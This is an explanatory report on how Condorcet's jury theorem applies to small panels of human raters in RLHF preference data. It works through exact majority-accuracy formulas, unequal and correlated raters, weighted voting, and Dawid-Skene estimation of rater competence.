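# Small rater panels in preference data and what the jury theorem says about them

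## What a rater panel is and what Condorcet's jury theorem says

Companies that build language models train them partly on human judgments. A person reads a prompt and two responses, then marks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these judgments and uses them to train the model to give the kind of response people chose. The person is a rater (many papers write "annotator" or "labeler"), the prompt with its two responses is a comparison, and the raters who judge the same comparison form a panel. In most datasets, a panel has one to three members.

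People often cite Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result in probability theory, as a reason to trust the judgment of a large group. Its best-known conclusion is that, under certain assumptions, the majority becomes practically certain to be right as the group grows without limit. Preference data may come from only one or three raters, so it is not obvious how the theorem applies.

### From one choice to a trained model

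Suppose a user asks whether bleach and ammonia are safe to mix for cleaning. Response A warns that the mixture gives off toxic gas, and response B recommends it for stubborn stains. A rater who picks A produces one record containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Some interfaces ask for a rating on a scale instead. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties. The developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced each rating to a preference for one response over the other before training.

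Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for the whole procedure. After its first training, a language model only continues text, so developers begin by teaching it to answer questions. They then collect comparisons from raters and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) includes another step before the reward model is trained, in which the developer combines the answers of raters who judged the same output, for instance by majority rule. This step is unnecessary when the panel has only one rater. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language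 model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they still depend on the raters' choices.

To train the reward model, developers need a rule that links scores to choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a positive strength and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths added together. With strengths e^a and e^b, where a and b are the scores of the two responses, that share is

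P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

which is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points 0.88. Only the difference matters; adding ten to every score changes nothing. For each recorded choice, the reward model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice. If the chosen response leads by one point the penalty is 0.31, and if it trails by one point the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to bring down the average penalty over the dataset.

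The formula describes which responses raters choose, not whether they choose well. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often not correct in any absolute sense, since both responses may be wrong and the rater picks the less wrong one. He also contrasts a question with one right answer, who the president of the United States is, with a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where it is much harder to say what "better" would mean. RLHF methods mostly ignore this difference. According to Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, the methods assume that a true reward function lies behind the data and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. Under that assumption, one response in a comparison is in fact better (ties aside), and a rater's competence, written p, can be defined as the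 probability that the rater picks it.

### The theorem and its two conclusions

The jury theorem starts from the same idea of a right answer that voters hit or miss. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in his *Essai* of 1785, which Swetz and Barnett call a pioneering application of probability theory to social issues. Later authors put it into modern form. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists the assumptions, and they carry over to raters like this:

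- There are exactly two options, here the two responses, and one of them is correct.
- Every rater votes for exactly one option, and the majority decides.
- All raters have the same competence p.
- That competence is above one half, so each rater does better than a coin.
- The votes are independent: one rater's error on a comparison makes another rater's error on it neither more nor less likely.

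Majority accuracy is the probability that the majority of a panel picks the better response. Under these assumptions, it rises as an odd panel gets larger and approaches 1 as the panel grows without limit. (The panel has to be odd because an even one can tie.) People who cite the theorem often treat the two conclusions as one, but they have separate proofs and different uses.

Larger odd panels do better because adding two raters to an odd panel corrects more wrong verdicts than it overturns right ones. The new raters can change the verdict only if the panel was split by a single vote and both of them side with the minority. They correct a wrong verdict if both are right and overturn a right one if both are wrong. One-vote verdicts are right more often than wrong by a factor of p/(1 − p), so there are more right verdicts to overturn than wrong ones to correct. But the new raters are both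 right more often than both wrong by the square of that factor, so corrections outnumber overturned right verdicts by a factor of p/(1 − p). At a competence of 0.7, that makes seven corrections for every three right verdicts overturned.

The limit has a shorter proof. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a very large panel settles close to p. Since p is above one half, the chance that this share falls below one half shrinks toward zero.

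Both conclusions reverse when raters do worse than a coin flip (p below one half). According to MathWorld's entry on the theorem, every increase in jury size then lowers the chance of a correct decision, so the best jury has one member. A larger panel can also do worse when raters differ in competence. If a developer adds two careless raters to one careful rater, the majority of the three can be less accurate than the careful rater alone.

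The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats increasing reliability as the more appropriate version of the "wisdom of crowds" and infallibility in the limit as untenable, mainly because independence is harder to achieve than it seems. Voters who never meet and vote in secret do not influence one another, but their votes can still be correlated, because the same evidence or the same distraction affects all of them. Raters likewise work alone but read the same two responses under the same instructions, so a fluent falsehood that fools one of them will probably fool others.

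### Why the theorem comes up in debates about AI

Alignment means making AI systems behave in line with human goals and values, and somebody has to decide what those are. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish two ways of deciding. Democratic approaches let the people affected by a system set the norms for its behavior, while "epistocratic" approaches leave this to philosophical theories or to experts on norms. One argument for democratic approaches is that a large public is more likely to get the answer right, and Steingrüber and Baum write that this argument usually relies on Condorcet's theorem. More modestly, Conitzer and colleagues expect input from a broader group to give more accurate feedback on questions of truthfulness, partly because diverse people are less likely to miss something important.

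Steingrüber and Baum doubt that the theorem can support democratic alignment, because real voters almost never satisfy its assumptions of independence and competence. Mathematicians have proved versions with weaker assumptions, but a defender of democratic alignment still has to show that these hold for the case at hand.

They also point out that experts can invoke the theorem for an electorate made up only of experts. This seems right, since the theorem's two quantities are the number of voters and their competence, and nothing in it favors the public over specialists. The choice between more voters and more competent ones also arises outside political philosophy, as when a developer with a fixed budget decides whether to pay three crowd workers or one doctor to compare two pieces of medical advice.

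Their remaining objection is that the theorem needs a fact for the voters to be right or wrong about. Many people want a vote on the values of AI systems because they are unsure whether such facts exist, so it is awkward for them to claim that the vote will find them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy weakens this objection a little by noting that jury theorems do not require moral truths independent of all human opinion. A standard that a society had constructed before the vote would do. Some jury theorems also cover voters who each judge only what is good for themselves, and define the collectively correct option as, for example, the one that is good for most of them. Applying such a theorem to preference data would change the question, since the right answer would then depend on which people count.

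How serious the objection is depends on what a developer wants from raters, and Coyne distinguishes several roles. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, their 2022 model, to their own preferences, with the raters as extensions of themselves. The right answer is then whatever the researchers would have picked, and one can ask how often a rater picks it. Raters may instead supply evidence about an objective fact, such as what bleach and ammonia do when mixed, and here Coyne allows that "Condorcet-style reasoning" may justify reducing the votes to a single verdict. If the aim is to learn what a community thinks, the split in the votes is the finding, and a majority verdict discards it. If raters have the authority to decide how a system should behave, as a legislature does, their vote can be legitimate without being correct, so the theorem doesn't apply. Most comparisons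 in a general dataset probably mix these roles, and the instructions to raters rarely separate them.

Using RLHF does not by itself make alignment democratic. Steingrüber and Baum treat it as a technique for putting norms into a system, and the choices it uses can come from experts or the public.

### One verdict and a whole dataset

Steingrüber and Baum summarize the theorem by its limit, in which the probability of a correct majority approaches one as the number of voters increases. They then restate this as the claim that a bigger electorate gives a more reliable result, which is the theorem's other conclusion. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) lists the need for a very large number of individuals among the theorem's limitations, along with the requirements of equal competence and independence.

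The limit does not give the accuracy of a panel of three raters, or even of thirty. The other conclusion is somewhat useful, since it guarantees that three equally competent, independent raters are more accurate than one. It does not give the size of the gain, which a developer needs to know before tripling the cost of labeling, but that size depends on p and can be calculated exactly. For a panel of one, the majority accuracy is p, so the theorem adds nothing.

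Condorcet's voters all answer the same question, whereas a dataset with one rater per comparison may hold a hundred thousand votes but has only one on each question. The size of the dataset therefore doesn't supply the large numbers that the theorem relies on. In an account quoted by Coyne, Anthropic's researchers say they did little filtering of their raters in 2022 and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. That crowd was spread over the whole dataset. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) draws a similar contrast with elections. In the standard voting model each voter ranks all the candidates, while a rater compares a few of the possible responses, with no guarantee about who judges which.

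Collecting more comparisons does not make any single verdict more reliable. If one rater with a competence of 0.7 judges each of 10,000 comparisons, about 3,000 of the recorded choices are wrong. If 90,000 more comparisons are collected in the same way, about 30,000 of the 100,000 choices are wrong, which is still 30 percent.

Suppose that in 1,000 of these comparisons one response answers the user's question and the other dodges it, and that answering is better. About 700 raters will have chosen the answer and 300 the dodge. If their errors are independent, the majority is almost certain to favor answering. A reward model that responds only to this distinction reaches its lowest average penalty when it scores answers about 0.85 points above dodges, since that gap corresponds to a probability of 0.7. It then ranks all 1,000 pairs correctly, including the roughly 300 that raters got wrong.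 This is called pooling across items, because votes on other comparisons help to predict the verdict on this one. Conitzer and colleagues describe fitting a reward model to data from diverse people as an implicit and rather opaque or flawed form of aggregation.

So what a reward model learns from a whole dataset can be far more reliable than any single verdict in it. In the example, this works because the 1,000 comparisons share a feature that the reward model can detect, and raters judge that feature correctly more often than not. If raters tend to misjudge it, pooling their votes makes the reward model confidently wrong. And if one response is better only because the other gets a date wrong, votes on unrelated comparisons may not help, and the verdict is only as reliable as the one to three people who made it.

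## Exact accuracy of panels of one, three and five raters, 1785 to 2013

Calculating the exact accuracy of a panel of three or five raters takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and the method is about as old as Condorcet's theorem. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Laplace gave the first formal proof of the theorem in 1812. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, write that interest in the accuracy of group judgments then seemed dead for more than a century after Poisson's 1837 book on jury verdicts, and that Condorcet's own work was forgotten until Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958. Most results on groups with unequal members came later, from economists and political scientists who had committees and courts in mind. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations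 from the formulas.

### Equally competent, independent raters

Take an odd number n of raters, all with competence p and all independent. The majority is right when at least m = (n + 1)/2 of them are right. The probability that one particular set of h raters is right and everyone else is wrong is p^h (1 − p)^(n − h), and there are C(n, h) such sets (read "n choose h"). Adding up the cases from m to n gives the binomial formula:

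P_n = Σ C(n, h) p^h (1 − p)^(n − h), for h = m, …, n.

With three raters the sum has only two terms. All three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), so

P₃ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The majority of three independent raters, each with competence p, is correct with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When p is 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. For five raters the probability is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵, or 0.837 at the same competence.

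Majority accuracy by panel size, for equally competent and independent raters (own calculations):

| Competence | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters | 101 raters | Smallest odd panel that reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.633 | 0.844 | 269 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 | 0.979 | 67 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 | above 0.999 | 17 |
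| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.988 | above 0.999 | 7 |

(The 17 is a little harsh, since fifteen raters with a competence of 0.7 miss the 95 percent mark by about a thousandth of a percentage point.)

Grofman and colleagues call the approach to certainty "quite rapid", giving the example of thirteen voters with a competence of 0.8, whose majority is right more than 99 percent of the time. The approach is slow when competence is close to 0.5. Three voters with a competence of 0.51 produce a correct majority with probability 0.515, while Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that 100,000 such voters would do so with probability 0.99999999987.

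Subtracting p from the formula for three raters gives the gain over one:

P₃ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The gain is zero at a competence of one half, where the votes carry no information, and zero again at 1, where there is nothing left to correct. It peaks at p ≈ 0.79, where it is 0.096. So a developer who triples the number of votes can buy at most 9.6 percentage points of accuracy per comparison, and with raters at 0.6 gets half of that. Grofman and colleagues give a version for panels of any size, in which each further pair of raters adds its own term. Going from n raters to n + 2 adds

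C(n, m) [p(1 − p)]^m (2p − 1).

Going from three raters to five adds 3[p(1 − p)]²(2p − 1) to the panel's accuracy, where p is the probability that each rater is correct. This gain never exceeds 5.4 percentage points. Five raters are at most 14.7 points more accurate than one, and that maximum occurs when p is about 0.76.

Panels remove a larger share of errors when their raters are more accurate, which gains in percentage points can obscure. At a competence of 0.95, using three raters instead of one raises accuracy by only 4.3 points, but it cuts the error rate from 5 percent to 0.7 percent. At 0.55, the error rate drops from 45 percent to 42.5 percent.

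The table also allows a comparison between more raters and better ones. A single rater at 0.8 is more accurate than eleven at 0.6, and a single rater at 0.7 is more accurate than five at 0.6. Grofman and colleagues state a formula for this exchange, under the name "Dummkopf-Witkopf Theorem". If competence drops from p to p − x, a group of n needs roughly

n × 0.25x(2p − 1 − x) / [p(1 − p)(p − x − 0.5)²]

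extra members to keep its accuracy. To match three raters at 0.7 with raters at 0.6, the formula asks for 10.7 extra people, or about fourteen in all. It is an approximation, but a close one here: by the exact binomial sum, thirteen such raters reach 0.771 and fifteen reach 0.787, against a target of 0.784.

These figures all average over verdicts of different reliability. If each rater is right with probability p and the two responses are equally likely beforehand to be the better one, the odds that a verdict is right are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the winning margin. A two-to-one verdict has a margin of one, so it is right with probability p, the same as a single vote. When p is 0.7, a unanimous verdict from three raters is right 92.7 percent of the time. The panel is unanimous on 37 percent of comparisons and split on the other 63 percent, but a dataset that stores only the majority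 choice does not record which verdicts were unanimous.

If a coin breaks ties, adding a second rater with the same competence p does not change accuracy. The two are both right with probability p², they split with probability 2p(1 − p), and the coin picks the better response in half of the splits, so the total is p² + p(1 − p) = p. For the same reason, a panel of four is exactly as accurate as a panel of three. *Are Two Better than One?*, by Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, shows that if the two raters differ in competence, the pair's accuracy is the average of their individual accuracies. Pairing a rater at 0.9 with one at 0.6 therefore gives 0.75, which is worse than the better rater alone.

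Breaking ties with a coin wastes information, though. When two raters who are each right 70 percent of the time agree, their shared verdict is right 84 percent of the time. The developer can send only the comparisons on which they disagree to a third rater. This is as accurate as a three-rater panel, because a third vote cannot change a verdict on which the first two agree, and it uses an average of 2.42 votes per comparison instead of three.

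### Raters of unequal competence

Real raters are not equally good. With competences p₁, p₂ and p₃, and votes still independent, three raters have a majority accuracy of

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

Suppose a careful rater has a competence of 0.9 and two hurried ones have 0.6 each. The formula gives 0.54 + 0.54 + 0.36 − 0.648 = 0.792, so the developer would do better to use the careful rater's answers alone. The hurried raters change the verdict only when both disagree with the careful one. This corrects a wrong answer on 3.6 percent of comparisons (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) but overturns a right one on 14.4 percent (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4).

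The same panel does well when compared with its average member instead. Its average competence, which is how often a member picked at random would be right, is 0.7, and the majority is right nine percentage points more often. The panel is also more accurate than three raters who each have a competence of exactly 0.7, whose majority is right with probability 0.784. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, proved that if every member has a competence of at least one half, the majority is at least as accurate as the average member.

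Their proof rests on what happens when competence moves from a weaker member to a stronger one while the total stays the same. For three raters the formula above can be rearranged as

p₃(p₁ + p₂) − p₁p₂(2p₃ − 1).

Moving competence from rater 2 to rater 1 keeps the sum p₁ + p₂ the same but lowers the product p₁p₂. If p₃ is at least one half, lowering the product raises the majority's accuracy or leaves it unchanged. So an unequal panel is at least as accurate as an equal one with the same average, and by Condorcet's theorem the equal panel is at least as accurate as its average member.

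Ben-Yashar and Paroush (2000), in *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem*, made the same comparison for jurors who all have a competence above one half. They gave the condition under which the majority of an odd-sized jury is more accurate than a single juror drawn at random, and showed that the inequality also holds for an odd-sized subset drawn at random from the jury. The random subset is the more useful case for preference data, because developers often have a large pool of raters and assign each comparison to the few who are free. If the pool is large and the assignment is random, the first table applies with p as the pool's average competence. Differences between raters average out over the dataset but still matter on any one comparison.

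Neither theorem promises that the majority will beat the best member, and both require every member to have a competence of at least one half. Without that requirement, the majority can do worse than the average member. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) gives the example of one perfect member and two with a competence of 0.28. Their average competence is 0.52, but the majority is right only 48 percent of the time. In preference data, the two weak members could be raters who reward length in comparisons where the shorter response is usually better.

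Owen and colleagues worked out which spread of competence makes a majority most accurate, and which makes it least accurate, for a given average. Their results imply that when the average is above 0.625, a panel of three is least accurate if its members are equally competent. Three independent raters who average 0.7 are therefore right at least 78.4 percent of the time, however the competence is divided among them. At lower averages, an unequal panel can be less accurate than an equal one. Three raters who average 0.55 can fall to 0.544, slightly below their own average, if one is perfect and the other two have a competence of 0.325. Owen and colleagues also proved that an average above one half is enough for the majority to approach certainty as the group grows. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, later found the exact conditions for that limit, but these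 don't determine how accurate a panel of three is.

A developer who can tell raters apart can do better than one vote each. The best rule for independent raters is a weighted vote in which a rater with competence p gets the weight

w = ln[p / (1 − p)],

the logarithm of the odds that this rater is right. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982 and to Shapley and Grofman in 1984. Grofman and colleagues list earlier versions in engineering and computing, including a 1961 dissertation on making digital systems reliable through redundant parts.

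The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose the two responses start out equally likely to be the better one. A vote for A from a rater with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favor of A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B from that rater divides them by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the response with the larger total weight is more likely to be the better one. A rater with accuracy 0.5 gets a weight of zero. A rater below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so that rater's vote counts toward the other response. A rater's weight does not depend on who else is on the panel.

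For the panel of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two hurried raters together can't outweigh the careful one, so the weighted vote always matches the careful rater's vote and has an accuracy of 0.9. Grofman and colleagues give a five-member example in which the weaker members do contribute. With competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the best member alone is right 90 percent of the time, the simple majority 88 percent (the paper gives 87), and the weighted vote 93 percent. The weighted vote follows the two strong members when they agree and the majority of the other three when they disagree.

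According to Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, a simple majority of three is more accurate than its best member if the other two have a larger combined weight. Two equally competent raters would each need a competence above 0.75 to improve on a rater at 0.9. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan also proved that adding two raters improves any odd panel if their combined weight exceeds that of its strongest member. For example, raters at 0.6 and 0.65 improve any odd panel whose members are all at 0.7, even though both are less competent than everyone already on it.

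Small changes in competence can switch the best rule from one extreme to the other. In another example from Grofman and colleagues, the best rule for a panel with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 is to follow the third member. If the first member improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority. The developer therefore needs accurate estimates of competence to set the weights, and making those estimates without an answer key is a separate problem. Grofman and colleagues also expected the best rule to have only a small advantage over simple majority in large groups. In the earlier panel of three, with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the advantage is eleven percentage points.

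### Errors that raters share

The calculations so far assume that raters make errors independently. The usual measure of dependence between two raters is the correlation c between whether one is right and whether the other is. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Two raters with the same competence p are both wrong with probability (1 − p)² + c·p(1 − p). At a competence of 0.7, both are wrong on 9 percent of comparisons when c = 0 and 13.2 percent when c = 0.2.

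Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, give a formula for majority accuracy when every pair of jurors has the same correlation and there is no correlation of a higher order, meaning none among three or more jurors beyond what the pairs already imply. For three raters it reduces to

P₃ = 3p² − 2p³ − 3c·p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

and the gain over one rater becomes

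P₃ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(1 − 3c).

A correlation of 0.1 removes 30 percent of the gain from using three raters, whatever their competence. At c = 1/3 the gain is zero, and above that the panel is less accurate than a single rater. An example that often appears in this literature has p = 0.55 and c = 0.4. The gain is then 0.02475 × (−0.2) = −0.005, which reduces the accuracy of three raters to 0.545. The general formula gives 0.520 for five raters, so enlarging the panel reduces accuracy further.

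It is strange that a correlation of 0.4 should do more harm than a correlation of 1. Three raters who always agree are simply one rater three times over, with accuracy p. The explanation lies in the assumption about higher-order correlation. Suppose instead that on a fraction c of comparisons some shared cue leads all three raters to the same judgment, which is right with probability p, and that on the rest they judge independently. The correlation between any two raters is again c, but now the accuracy is

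P₃ = p + (1 − c)·p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

which never drops below p.

Majority accuracy of three raters with a competence of 0.7, under both assumptions (own calculations):

| Correlation between two raters | No higher-order correlation | Shared judgment on some comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| 0.1 | 0.759 | 0.776 |
| 0.2 | 0.734 | 0.767 |
| 1/3 | 0.700 | 0.756 |
| 0.4 | 0.683 | 0.750 |

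So the correlation between pairs of raters does not determine how accurate a panel is. Kaniovski and Zaigraev call the omission of higher-order terms a modeling assumption and derive the next term in an appendix. For three competent jurors, a positive third-order correlation always lowers accuracy. The shared-judgment model gives higher accuracy because its third-order correlation is negative. The threshold of one third is therefore better treated as a warning than as a fixed value. In both models, even a small positive correlation between raters shrinks the gain from a panel.

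Their formula suits only small panels. If every pair must have the same correlation and the higher-order terms are zero, the largest possible c shrinks toward zero as the group grows, so the model cannot describe a large crowd whose members share a strong bias. The 2026 paper is mainly about a jury whose members learn over time while growing agreement among them harms their judgment. When all four rates in the model are 1, juries of three and five always end up less accurate than a single juror who learns alone, and only juries of seven or more can end up more accurate. The harm in that model comes from jurors reinforcing one another, which is probably a minor problem for raters who never meet.

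Raters may also depend on one person. Grofman and colleagues include a theorem about a group whose members each copy an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judge alone. If everyone, including the leader, has a competence of 0.6 and the probability of copying is 0.2, a very large group is right only 60 percent of the time. When the leader is wrong, each of the others is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the majority is wrong too. A panel of the leader and two others is right with probability 0.631, compared with 0.648 without copying. The small panel therefore keeps most of its modest gain over a single rater, while the very large group loses the near-perfect accuracy it would have without copying under the limit theorem.

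### Easy and hard comparisons

Raters' errors will be correlated if some comparisons are harder than others, even if the raters never copy each other and have no cue in common. Suppose that half of the comparisons are easy, with a competence of 0.9, and half are so hard that raters can only guess, with a competence of 0.5. A developer who knew only the average competence, 0.7, would expect three raters to reach 0.784. They actually reach 0.972 on the easy half and 0.5 on the hard half, which averages to 0.736. The gain over a single rater is therefore 0.036, less than half of the expected 0.084.

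The correlation formula gives the same answer. Over the whole dataset, if one rater is wrong, the comparison is more likely to be hard, so the next rater is more likely to be wrong too. The correlation equals the variance of competence across comparisons divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average competence. Here it is 0.04/0.21 = 0.19, and 0.7 + 0.084 × (1 − 3 × 0.19) is again 0.736. The match is exact because competence on the easy and hard comparisons is equally far from the average, which makes the third-order correlation zero. A wider gap between the two can eliminate the gain from using three raters. If raters' competence is 0.965 on half the comparisons and 0.435 on the other half, three raters are right 70 percent of the time, the same as one.

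Differences between comparisons thus have the opposite effect from differences between raters. With average competence at 0.7, three equally competent raters had a majority accuracy of 0.784 when all comparisons were equally hard. Spreading competence unevenly over the raters (0.9, 0.6, 0.6) raised this to 0.792, while spreading it unevenly over comparisons lowered it from 0.784 to 0.736. A stronger rater can make up for a weak one, but a hard comparison makes all the raters less accurate at once.

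In the example with competences of 0.9 on the easy half of the items and 0.5 on the other half, no panel of any size can exceed an accuracy of 0.75. Even a panel that gets every easy item right will get only half of the others right on average. Five raters reach 0.746, and eleven reach 0.750 to three decimals.

This ceiling is an instance of a theorem that Dietrich and Spiekermann published in *Economics and Philosophy* in 2013. Their example is a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The same figures can mislead economists who work separately, so Dietrich and Spiekermann assume independence only within a given problem, which includes the correct answer and everything that influences several voters at once. For raters, a problem would be a comparison plus the instructions, the interface and anything else they share.

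Competence then has to be defined problem by problem too. Voters may do worse than a coin on some problems. What the theorem requires is a tendency to do better: for any distance from one half, a competence that far above it must be at least as likely to occur as a competence that far below it. All voters must also have the same competence on the same problem. Under these premises, majority accuracy never falls as an odd group grows, but it approaches

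Pr(p > ½) + ½ Pr(p = ½),

the share of problems on which voters do better than a coin plus half the share on which they do exactly as well as one. In the running example that is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. In the words of their abstract, "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

The theorem's result depends on the premise about competence, as a counterexample in the same paper shows. Voters have a competence of 0.99 on half of the problems and 0.49 on the rest, which averages to 0.74. A very large group is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second, so its overall accuracy falls to about 0.5. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that asking one economist would be better than asking many. That is true of a large enough group, but accuracy first rises slightly, to 0.742 with three voters, and then falls slowly, to 0.739 with seven and 0.71 with 101.

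A more lopsided case may be closer to preference data. Suppose raters have a competence of 0.9 on four comparisons out of five, but only 0.3 on the fifth, where most of them prefer a fluent falsehood. One rater is right 78 percent of the time, a panel of three 82.1 percent and a panel of five 82.6 percent. Moving from one rater to three raises accuracy on the ordinary comparisons from 90 to 97.2 percent and lowers it on the deceptive ones from 30 to 21.6 percent. Beyond five raters, overall accuracy falls toward 80 percent, because there are almost no errors left to correct on the ordinary comparisons, while the majority becomes more likely to be wrong on the deceptive ones.

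## Judging raters by their answers across many items, 1979 to 2018

To weight votes well, developers need to know how competent each rater is, but they rarely have an answer key to measure this with. If the same raters judge many comparisons, their answers provide evidence about who is reliable. A rater's votes on other comparisons then determine how much weight their vote on a given comparison gets, which is an early form of pooling across items. Statisticians first developed the method for medical records. Crowdsourcing researchers adopted it when websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk made it cheap to hire strangers for small tasks.

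### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) dealt with errors in patient records, where several clinicians may classify the same patient differently and nobody knows the true answer. In their model, each clinician has a fixed table of error rates, which gives the probability of each possible answer for each possible truth. Given the truth, the clinicians' answers are independent. When raters compare two responses shown in random order, each rater's table reduces to a single number, the competence p.

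The problem looks circular, because estimating competence requires the right answers and finding the right answers requires competence. The EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm starts with a guess and improves both in turn. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label video clips for boredom, confusion and the like, lists four steps. For comparisons they are:

1. Guess the better response in each comparison, usually by majority vote.
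2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate how often each rater picked the better response.
3. Use these competences to recalculate the probability that each response is the better one, with Bayes' theorem, as in the weighted vote.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. Since the guesses are now probabilities, a rater who picks a response with a probability of 0.8 gets 0.8 of a right answer.

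Suppose three independent raters with competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 judge the same very large set of comparisons. They are unanimous on 51 percent. The other two outvote rater 1 on 11 percent, rater 2 on 15 percent and rater 3 on 23 percent. These four shares are the algorithm's only input.

Estimated competence by round (own calculations):

| Round | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
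| Agreement with the majority | 0.890 | 0.850 | 0.770 |
| After one re-estimate | 0.878 | 0.824 | 0.724 |
| After two | 0.879 | 0.817 | 0.710 |
| After four | 0.884 | 0.812 | 0.704 |
| True competence | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.700 |

The first row makes the two weaker raters look better than they are, because their own votes count toward the majority they are compared with. Later rounds of the algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", correct this, though rater 1's estimate first moves the wrong way and then slowly moves back.

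The estimates don't change any verdict in this panel, because raters 2 and 3 together have slightly more weight than rater 1. The best weighted vote is therefore the simple majority, which is right 90.2 percent of the time. But the estimates show which verdicts to trust. A unanimous verdict is right 98.8 percent of the time, and when raters 1 and 2 outvote rater 3, they are right 93.9 percent of the time. When raters 2 and 3 outvote rater 1, they are right only 50.9 percent of the time, which is barely better than chance, so the developer would do better to ask a fourth person.

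The EM algorithm adjusts its estimates step by step to make the observed votes more probable, but it can stop at a local maximum and miss the best estimates. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe it as highly sensitive to its starting point. *Spectral Methods Meet EM*, by Yuchen Zhang, Xi Chen, Dengyong Zhou and Michael Jordan, later addressed this by computing a good starting point from the data and then refining it with EM.

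### What agreement between raters reveals

The same competences can be found without any iteration. Two independent raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

They disagree when exactly one of them is right, with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂. Subtracting this from the agreement rate gives a product:

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

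A rater's edge is 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. How often two raters agree gives the product of their edges, and the three pairs among three raters are enough to solve for all three edges.

In the example, raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of comparisons, raters 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and raters 2 and 3 on 62 percent. The products are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other raters' edges:

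(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

Rater 1's edge is 0.8, which means a competence of 0.9. Dividing 0.48 by 0.8 gives rater 2 an edge of 0.6 and a competence of 0.8, and dividing 0.32 by 0.8 gives rater 3 an edge of 0.4 and a competence of 0.7, all without using the right answer to any item.

Two raters would not be enough. An agreement rate of 0.74 fits competences of 0.9 and 0.8, but it also fits a perfect rater paired with one at 0.74, or two raters at about 0.85. Even three raters leave two solutions, because 0.64 also has a negative square root. Raters with competences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree exactly as often, so the developer has to assume that the raters are better than chance on the whole. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) generalizes the result to cases where the two answers need not be equally common and a rater may be better at recognizing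 one than the other. Three informative raters still suffice if the developer knows whether one of them is better or worse than chance.

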